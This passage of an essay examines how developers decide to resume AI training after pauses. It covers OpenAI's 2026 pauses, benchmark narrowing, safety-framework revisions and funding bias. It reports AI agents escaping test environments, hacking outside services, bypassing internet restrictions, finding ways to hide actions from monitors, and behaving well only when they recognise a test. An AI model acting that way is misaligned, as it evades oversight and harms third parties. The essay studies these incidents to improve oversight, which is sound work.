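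This was a better arrangement than most proposals for an AI halt. The investigators wrote the conditions down before the repairs began, and the people who checked them did not work on the Shuttle. In the summer of 2005 the group found that NASA had met twelve of the fifteen conditions. NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding debris, had not made the Shuttle tough enough to withstand an impact, and could not reliably repair damage in orbit. The group added that these failures didn't necessarily make the Shuttle unsafe. The reviewers had no power to stop a launch, and NASA judged the remaining risk acceptable.

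*Discovery* took off on 26 July 2005. A piece of foam weighing about 0.4 kg came off the tank but missed the spacecraft. NASA grounded the fleet the next day and did not fly another Shuttle until July 2006. *Discovery* landed safely, so if the criterion was only that this crew survive, there was no false pass. But foam had destroyed *Columbia*, and foam loss was one of the three problems NASA had not solved.

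NASA had met twelve of the fifteen conditions, but that count overstated its progress towards safety. The twelve were the easiest to meet, as they would be for any organisation, and the other three were the most closely connected with the accident. The same could happen with a treaty that listed fifteen milestones for AI. By the time a developer had achieved twelve, it would have spent years and a great deal of money, and the last three would look like obstacles to a project that was nearly ready. Seven members of the Stafford–Covey group complained separately about schedule pressure. NASA had set a series of launch dates that it could not keep, and people in the programme told the seven members that they would have gone about the work very differently if they had known it would take more than two years.

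NASA's best defence was that nobody could find out on the ground exactly how a fuel tank behaves during a launch. The better cameras it had installed to meet another of the conditions recorded the foam coming off, so the flight produced evidence that NASA needed and could not easily have obtained otherwise. AI developers can make a similar argument, since the only way to be sure that a safety method works on a larger model is to train that model. This argument supports a small step that people would survive if it went wrong, but it is much weaker when applied to lifting an entire halt.

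### Dropping the condition

Unlike NASA, which tried to meet its conditions, the UK government resumed support for fracking in England without the evidence it had asked for. Fracking extracts gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure, which can set off small earthquakes. In November 2019, after a magnitude 2.9 tremor near Blackpool, ministers imposed a moratorium until there was "compelling new evidence" that companies could frack safely. In 2022 they asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had advanced, and the Survey replied that forecasting these earthquakes remained a scientific challenge. The government published that reply on 22 September 2022 and lifted the moratorium the same day.

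Ministers lifted the fracking moratorium without claiming to have the evidence that was supposed to come first. Russia had invaded Ukraine, gas was very expensive, and the business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, argued that tolerating more risk and disturbance was in the national interest. He also used the lack of evidence as a reason to lift the moratorium, arguing that companies had fracked too few wells in Britain to produce good data and needed to drill more.

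His first argument has some merit. An energy crisis raises the benefit of resuming and so lowers the confidence a judge should demand, but usually by less than people might expect. If the benefit doubles, a 90% threshold falls to 9/(9 + 2), or about 82%. A minister who thinks circumstances have changed should therefore accept somewhat weaker evidence and be able to say how much weaker, but an emergency rarely justifies asking for no evidence at all.

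With AI, the emergency would probably come from a rival. A government that had promised to wait for a proven safety method might learn that another country was training a much larger model and decide that it could no longer wait. Even Lifland would accept resumption in roughly that situation. If a treaty had no provision for this, the parties would be most likely to abandon its research milestones when they were racing and had the least time to be careful.

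Rishi Sunak's government restored the moratorium five weeks later, before anyone had fracked a well. A restart of AI training might be harder to undo. In five weeks a developer could make considerable progress on a large training run, and it would still have the resulting model after the next government reversed the decision.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by stopping its research models from executing code or using tools that could reach the internet, and considered each kind of work separately before letting it restart. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model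 learns from rewards for its behaviour. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI described this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after the two-week pause had ended. A second, wider pause followed in September.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | What it said it needed before restarting | Restart | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Secure and attack-test the research systems, extend monitoring | By 18 August | Two weeks |
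| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Check model behaviour and safeguards, get "more evidence of alignment" | 28 August | Start date not given |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Confirm that the security gap was closed, do more attack-testing | 1 October | 11 days |

In all three cases, OpenAI wrote the conditions, gathered the evidence and decided when to restart. But it stopped voluntarily, and it reports "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. As of 18 August, a significant part of the work on Astra, the powerful model it was about to release, was still waiting for stricter security. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. Restarting some tasks under stronger controls while others wait is sensible, and better than a single decision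 to restart everything.

The condition for the largest run is less clear. On 18 August OpenAI said that it was holding back the run partly to obtain more evidence of alignment. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it said that it had held back larger runs while it set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment, and had restarted the large run on 28 August once the new requirements were in place. A secure environment limits what a misaligned model can do without showing that the model is aligned. OpenAI may well have satisfied itself on both points, but it had not said in advance how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had obtained that much or had restarted the run only because the environment met the new standards.

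OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and gave models an opportunity to target the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. Astra never did. This large difference matters, but the test measures whether Astra repeats a mistake that OpenAI already knew about and had trained it to avoid, so it is weaker evidence about future incidents. Astra could also have left the security systems alone because it recognised the test.

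On 20 September, three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) both gave this date within a week of the event. ANI quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also points to 20 September. NDTV dated the incident to 2 September, probably because someone left off the zero.

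The eleven days start when OpenAI stopped the affected run, before it decided to stop everything else. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI made that second decision on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. If so, the wider pause lasted about six days.

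The leak had small consequences, but it was awkward for the August restart. OpenAI's safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to Business Standard, the monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had announced in August that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI had also said then that it was designing its controls so that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised internet access.

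So at least one of the security requirements was not working when OpenAI believed it was. This suggests that "the requirements are in place" meant that engineers had installed the controls but nobody had yet tried hard enough to get past them. Restarting on 28 August may still have been reasonable, since any complicated system will have some undiscovered faults, and OpenAI has not said that the run it restarted was the one that failed.

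### The restart on 1 October

OpenAI's conditions in September were more specific. It would resume once it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and "performed additional red-teaming", which means having people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. In a looser statement to the press, quoted by Condon, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Condon adds that OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

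An engineer can check whether a gap is closed, but a condition that calls for red-teaming requires only that it be done. A developer could carry out red-teaming, find twenty serious problems and still meet the condition as written. A better condition would state what the attackers must fail to do, how many should try and for how long. Confidence is a worse condition than red-teaming, because only OpenAI can judge whether it is confident.

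OpenAI appears to have done considerably more than the wording required. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline training environments and used its strongest models to attack their boundaries. The models escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, in some cases through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the problems, tightened its network restrictions and told the makers of the affected software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the September incident, although its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. A company that only wanted to appear careful would probably not have looked for so many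 embarrassing faults, or published them.

But OpenAI's conclusion from the campaign, in a passage that ANI quotes, was only that it had found no way online that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors. There could still be routes that take more effort, or easy ones that the monitors would notice, so a good deal depends on how well the monitors work.

METR and Redwood Research had also examined the monitors, each sending one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI has since told them that it has fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said in October that they had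 not verified the fixes.

The two outside reviewers assessed the monitoring system as of 21 July or earlier, and they left seven weeks before training resumed. In those seven weeks OpenAI expanded its monitoring, had the September incident and rebuilt much of its training environment. The review therefore doesn't show whether the system OpenAI restarted on 1 October was sound. The reviewers also agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information that they were not free to describe. Even so, the review is the strongest outside evidence in this episode, because in three weeks two people with good access found something important that the company had missed.

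The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, legislators, rival companies and anyone else who had heard about the pause might reasonably have believed it was still in force, and they could not have objected to the restart or asked to see the evidence for it. A developer could easily avoid this by announcing a restart a few days in advance.

Anthropic's conduct that summer is another reason not to rely on a developer's confidence. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It later restarted part of that work, again on its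 own judgement.

### Telling a sound quick restart from a premature one

The length of a pause is weak evidence of whether a developer restarted too early. Engineers can close a gap in a network filter in an afternoon and check it the next day, so eleven days may have been enough for that. NASA paused Shuttle flights for almost two and a half years, and foam still came off the tank when they resumed. Whether a restart was premature depends on what the developer knew at the time, and a few kinds of evidence would help an outsider find out.

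The most useful evidence would be the dated results of each round of attack-testing, in order. Suppose one company's testers found twelve ways out in the first round, four in the second and none in the third, which took place after the last repair and used as much effort as the first. That would be a good reason to restart. If another company ran one round, fixed the twelve faults it found and resumed, it would know only that it had fixed the faults it knew about. Both companies could truthfully report that they had found and repaired weaknesses. With the full results, readers could tell these cases apart and could also check whether a company had simply stopped at the first round that went well, which would be optional stopping again.

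With a second team, the company can estimate how many faults nobody has found, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the company's team finds eight faults, an outside team working separately finds ten, and five are on both lists. The company's team found half of the outside team's faults, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults, so there are about sixteen in total. The two teams have found thirteen of them, leaving about three. If only one fault were on both lists, the estimated total would be about eighty, and the company should not restart. The true number is likely to be higher than the estimate, because some faults are much harder to find and both teams will tend to miss them. The method also requires both teams to examine the same version of the system, which METR and Redwood did not have the chance to do in September.

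The record after a restart is also evidence of whether the new safeguards work, but it accumulates slowly. The Hugging Face attack and the September incident were about ten weeks apart. If serious escapes happened at random at that average rate, and the new safeguards made no difference, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing none in the first three weeks. That chance would fall to 5% only after about thirty weeks. Two incidents are a poor basis for estimating a rate, and unnoticed escapes would make the real rate higher. Even so, the absence of bad news by 23 October should not have been treated as proof that the safeguards worked.

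It would also help to know what finding would have kept training stopped. If the people in charge named one before testing began, their decision depended on the evidence. If they cannot name one, they would probably have restarted by early October whatever the attackers found, with a longer or shorter list of repairs. OpenAI abandoned the model that got out, so some findings could change its plans. The conditions it announced in September for its other models required more testing but did not mention any result that would count as failing.

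## Narrowing the benchmark

A developer that resumes scaling before meeting its criterion has to admit that something is missing, as NASA did in 2005. It can avoid this admission by narrowing the criterion, which means replacing a broad claim with an easier one under the same name. The judge then sees a real and honestly reported pass on a test that no longer covers what she cares about.

Narrowing often starts for good reasons, because nobody can test a broad claim directly. Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely unrestricted AI development is to cause a catastrophe over, say, 25 years. He expects governments to resist, since they may weigh the risks differently and would give up some of their freedom to decide. The council could instead judge narrower questions, perhaps a list of mathematical problems like the Millennium Prize Problems. Governments would find the list easier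 to accept, but they would learn much less about the risk of catastrophe from seeing it solved.

### Shrinking a claim about deception

Suppose a treaty allows scaling to resume once "we can detect deception in advanced models". On a natural reading, "deception" covers any case where a model leads people to believe something it has reason to think is false.

Because deception is hard to define, the developer's researchers start by counting only statements that contradict the model's own instructions. A sales assistant that denies a product fault it knows about counts as deceptive. An assistant that changes the subject does not, and neither does a model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. A pass therefore no longer shows that the tool would notice evasion or deliberate underperformance.

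The tool needs a lot of computing power, so the team tries it on a model one-hundredth the size of those it wants to train. A pass is then no direct evidence about advanced models, although the claim still refers to them.

To score the tool, the researchers need statements they know are lies. The easiest way to get them is to train the model to lie on cue about a few chosen subjects. When the tool is tested on these lies, a pass no longer shows that it would catch a habit of lying that the model picked up in ordinary training because lying was rewarded.

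The team also budgets 40 hours to look for lies that the tool misses. If an expert needs 400 hours on average to find such a lie, a 40-hour search will find nothing about 90% of the time, so a pass no longer shows that a determined search would fail.

Finally, the team sets a pass mark requiring the tool to catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag no more than 1% of true statements. It tests the tool on equal numbers of lies and true statements, and about 99% of the flags are correct. But if a model in ordinary use lies once in 10,000 statements, the tool will raise about 100 false alarms for each lie, and fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. Passing the test no longer shows that the tool is usable, because staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

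The researchers can defend every step on grounds of cost or clarity. Suppose the judge thinks a result has an 80% chance of carrying over from each narrower version to the broader one before it. If those chances are independent, the chance that it carries over across all five steps is 0.8⁵, about 33%. She would need to know about every step to work that out, and the milestone's name hasn't changed, so it gives her no sign of them.

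In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of "World-class internal red-teaming", now archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In the introduction, it described outperforming the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks (ways of talking a model past its safeguards), and staying ahead of state-sponsored attackers. The goal itself was to match or exceed those outsiders at finding jailbreaks in the filters for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic would assess in a report. It declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons filters. In practice, "world-class" had come to mean better than Anthropic's own bug bounty, although Anthropic had published the narrower wording from the start.

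### Construct validity

Since the 1950s, psychologists have used the term "construct validity" for the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. An intelligence test full of long written questions, for example, partly measures reading. In 1959, Donald Campbell, who warned about social indicators twenty years later, and Donald Fiske proposed two checks. Scores should agree with other ways of measuring the same thing, and they should not agree too closely with measures of something else.

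Many AI safety tests of a few years ago failed the second check. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined dozens of models' scores on standard tests of general ability into a single capability score for each model, then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. About half of the benchmarks matched it closely. For a test of moral judgement and another of truthfulness, the correlation was about 0.8, so capability accounted for roughly 64% of the variation in the rankings. Tests of social bias correlated with capability much less. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse, because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

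A benchmark that correlates highly with capability would make a perverse criterion for resuming scaling. During a halt, scores would barely move however good the safety research was, because capability would barely move. Once scaling resumed, scores would rise, and developers could cite the rise as evidence that lifting the halt had been right. The correlation doesn't make such a benchmark worthless, since models that know more may say fewer false things. The figures also describe only models from 2024 and earlier.

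### Passing with a different model

A developer can also keep the test and change which model takes it. Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, asks visitors to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differ only by luck, the best score will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the versions' true quality. To gauge the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any company was free to submit more versions.

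Meta's published score came from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, that ranked second. The version people could download ranked 32nd when it was added. Meta had labelled the first version experimental, but most people who heard that Maverick was the second-best model in the world would not have known that they couldn't get that version.

A similar gap affects the 3,000 hours of attacks that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* survived. The 183 participants, who could earn up to $15,000 each, attacked a prototype that was not intended for sale. It refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. These succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% against an unprotected model. The later public challenge appears to have used the practical version.

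The pass mark was also narrow. Only a universal jailbreak counted as success, meaning a single approach that worked on most of the ten forbidden questions and drew out about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But someone who wants help with one weapon needs an answer to only one question, so a jailbreak that fell short of this standard could still be enough.

Going 3,000 hours without a success also does not show that success is impossible. If attackers succeed at random at a constant rate of one success per 1,000 hours, they still have a 5% chance of no successes in 3,000 hours. In the public challenge, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and the expected number of successes at that rate is three or four. Four people got through every level, though only one did it with a clearly universal method. The two results are therefore compatible even if the second version was no weaker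 than the first.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The model itself can defeat a test if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. The model would meet a criterion that allows up to 1%, although its rate of misbehaviour in real use is ten times that limit.

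Models have been fairly good at telling tests from real use for some time. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions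 became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, and more common when they removed it. So some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement came from models noticing the test, though nobody knows exactly how much.

Later models have made such tests harder to interpret. When Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked on being tested in 58% of scenarios, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. In February 2026 Apollo saw so much of this in Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought its tests could provide little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further work. METR raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's risk report on the same model, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. Apollo's percentages count only the remarks that a model writes down,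 so they can't distinguish a model that suspects a test without mentioning it from a well-behaved one.

Keeping the questions secret helps against rehearsed answers, but a model may still recognise the style of a test it has never seen. This is a particular problem for a criterion about deception, because the models most able to deceive are probably also the best at spotting the test.

### Rewriting the criterion

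A developer that writes its own criterion can also revise it. The best record of this is the safety frameworks that AI companies have published since 2023, several of which have been revised many times. These frameworks work like resumption criteria in reverse. The developer may continue unless a model crosses a danger threshold, and then the developer must add safeguards or stop. Narrowing here means making the threshold harder to reach, or requiring less of the developer once a model reaches it.

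In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened this exception, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The change was made in a footnote, and many people continued to believe that the pause was unconditional.

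In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and moved the most demanding future ones, such as security against theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) argued that tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards were beyond any single company, citing a RAND report that described the strongest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic also considered defining the higher safeguards narrowly enough to comply easily, but rejected this because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy, and openly dropped part of the criterion instead.

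Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. A company that kept the promise and paused would fall behind, and one that used the exception would have an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Both seem likely. But abandoning a promise is at least clearer to the public than narrowing it, because people are still reassured by a narrowed promise.

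OpenAI's exception is more carefully written. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can do less to reduce the risk to the world once a rival has already raised it. Before adjusting them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

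The last condition would stop two companies that both followed it from undercutting each other in turn, because each would have to stay above the other. Not every company includes such a condition. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Google DeepMind added a provision to the third version of its framework that lets it weigh its risk against the risk competitors' models already pose. They warn that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that fixed standards would penalise the more careful company. That is a fair point about competition, but it doesn't address the risk to the public. If five developers each add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe and each considers its own share small,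 the total is nearly 10%.

OpenAI's framework has another weakness in its table of thresholds. When a model reaches Critical, the highest level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI could meet the literal wording with a written plan. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so either reading is arguable. If the table governs, development may resume once the safeguards exist on paper, before they are tested.

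*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reaches a harsher verdict. It is an "affordance analysis", which sorts a policy's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow something. The paper classes the evaluation of risks as a request, and finds that the chief executive may deploy highly dangerous capabilities on his own authority. This reading is strict, since no voluntary policy can guarantee very much, but it shows how little an outsider could hold the company to.

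Small changes of wording can have a similar effect. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025 and found that "would" had become "may" in many places, and that a commitment to outside testing of safeguards had been removed. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as speeding up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number. Some of these edits may reflect lessons learned, but neither company explained them, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

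### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research several times while its models were approaching it. Such AI could make progress too fast for anyone to control.

Until February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic's next threshold was a model that could do everything expected of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write an affirmative case, an argument identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February, according to its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, its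 new policy replaced the threshold with a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, previously the definition of the next level up. The affirmative case went from a requirement to a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic had reasonable grounds for calling the old test ambiguous, and it published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. But METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

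In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. The distinction is sensible, since people can write code twice as fast and still wait for the same experiments. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Self-reports in informal polls are poor evidence, but if the threshold had been doubled productivity, Anthropic would have passed it even if staff had exaggerated greatly.

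The policy's baseline also matters. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI. If the 2025 pace was one and a half times the earlier pace, doubling it would mean three times the earlier pace.

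In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just under two and called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that they had not. METR later estimated 1.9 from benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Given this evidence, an honest company could defend either answer, and if it had money at stake, it could easily come to believe the one that suited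 it.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

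Then, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said so in a filing for its planned stock market listing. The policy allows a decision based on expectation, but Anthropic could easily have waited for more data, so this is evidence against the view that companies only ever move thresholds out of reach.

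The policy rewrite may help to explain this. Anthropic had argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, a declaration commits it mainly to pursuing its own roadmap and reporting on progress. By Goodhart's law, a measure should become more reliable when less depends on it. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks that it might otherwise play down. The threshold may now be a better measurement, but crossing it no longer halts scaling.

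### Telling a correction from a retreat

Some changes to a criterion fix mistakes in a test or respond to evidence that it measures the wrong thing. Refusing every revision would leave those errors in place. Other changes are suspect, such as what medical researchers call outcome switching, in which a trial's sponsor changes what counts as success after seeing the results. To tell a correction from a weakening of the criterion, it helps to ask who proposed the change, when they proposed it, and whether it would have altered a pending result.

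| Change | Who proposed it | When | Effect on a pending result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic extends the interval between evaluations from three months to six (October 2024) | Anthropic | After finishing one round three days late | Would have made the late round punctual |
| Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves its security must stop (May 2025) | Anthropic | The month it activated that security standard | Unclear |
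| Anthropic removes the "entry-level researcher" threshold (February 2026) | Anthropic | Two weeks after calling it hard to rule out | Probably spared a coming model the affirmative case |
| Anthropic defines doubling as progress in capabilities (April 2026) | Anthropic, after readers' questions | Four months before the August assessment | Yes, if the other reading had stood |
| OpenAI begins rewriting its framework (August 2026) | OpenAI | While deciding whether Astra was Critical | Not known |

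Whether a change affects a pending result is the most useful of the three questions. The change in evaluation interval looks bad on the first two, but the company disclosed the lapse, and three days made little difference to safety. The removal of the entry-level threshold looks worse than Anthropic's explanation suggests, because it took away an obligation that the next model or two might well have triggered.

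*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra over that threshold. The timing is less suspicious than it looks, because OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. An announced review is better than a surprise one, but the developer is still writing the rules for a model that it has already built and wants to release.

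Judging a change by who proposes it can also mislead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the February rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. A newcomer may see a mistake that the people who made it are too proud to admit, or may not feel bound by other people's promises. A proposal from someone with nothing to gain would be more convincing, particularly if it made things harder for the developer. Anthropic's April 2026 revision did make the policy stricter, by letting the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews of its risk reports, but Anthropic wrote that revision too.

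A judge who suspects that new wording weakens the benchmark can score the pending result under both wordings and publish both scores. If they agree, the change can be judged on its merits. If the model passes only under the new wording, the old wording should apply to that model, and the new wording can take effect with the next one.

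## Funding only the optimistic work

A developer can also leave the criterion unchanged and influence the research that the judge reads. Suppose a method catches half of all hidden flaws, and twenty honest teams each test it on ten flaws. About thirteen teams will see four to six flaws caught. Each team has a 56 in 1,024 chance, or about 5.5%, of seeing eight or more caught, so on average about one of the twenty will. If the developer gives that team a large grant and sends its paper to the judge, the judge will read that the method caught at least eight flaws out of ten.

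If she treats this as the only result, she will be overconfident, because all twenty results together would show roughly 100 flaws caught out of 200. No team has hidden anything, and the other nineteen papers may be freely available, but nobody is paying to bring them to her attention.

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor, even when no single study is dishonest. It has several causes, which need different remedies. Sponsor bias enters through a study's design or write-up, as when a company compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival, and a careful reader can sometimes spot it. Publication bias arises when positive results appear in journals and negative ones do not. It can happen without a sponsor, and a complete list of studies would expose it. Selective funding happens earlier, when a sponsor chooses which questions, methods and people to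 support. Even if every team then reports honestly and publishes everything, the literature will favour the sponsor because nobody did the studies that would have balanced it.

The US tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper, who studied the link between asbestos and lung cancer. The link was real and his work was sound, but the industry benefited from having another cause of lung cancer to point to. A developer could similarly fund excellent research on whether tools find planted flaws, and none on whether planted flaws resemble accidental ones. The judge would read many honest papers on the first question and might find the lack of papers on the second reassuring.

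### Sharing the convenient results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking kills. In 1954 the industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research.

In the simulation, action A succeeds half the time and action B slightly more often, but the scientists do not know whether B is better or worse. In each round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Policymakers run no experiments, but start out doubting B and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist reads all the results and sends the policymakers only those in which B happened to do badly. Under many settings, the scientists become almost certain that B is better while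 the policymakers become almost certain that it is worse, even though every result they see is real.

On average, a policymaker's confidence in the truth changes each round according to

$$B_{t+1} = Y_S \times Y_P \times B_t$$

where $Y_S$, the effect of the scientists, is always above 1 and $Y_P$, the effect of the propagandist, is always below 1. If their product is below 1, a longer scientific debate leaves policymakers more confused. A judge deciding on a resumption criterion would be in a similar position if the developer forwarded only the results in which a safety method did well. Years of further research would then help her only if what she heard directly from scientists outweighed what the developer sent.

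The size of the studies matters a great deal. If a method that catches half of all flaws is tested once on 200 flaws, it has practically no chance of catching 80% of them. If the same 200 flaws are split into twenty tests of ten, about one test will show a score of 80% or higher. If they are split into 200 tests of one flaw each, about 100 tests will show a perfect score. Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist who runs its own experiments and publishes selectively should always split its budget into the smallest studies it can get away with.

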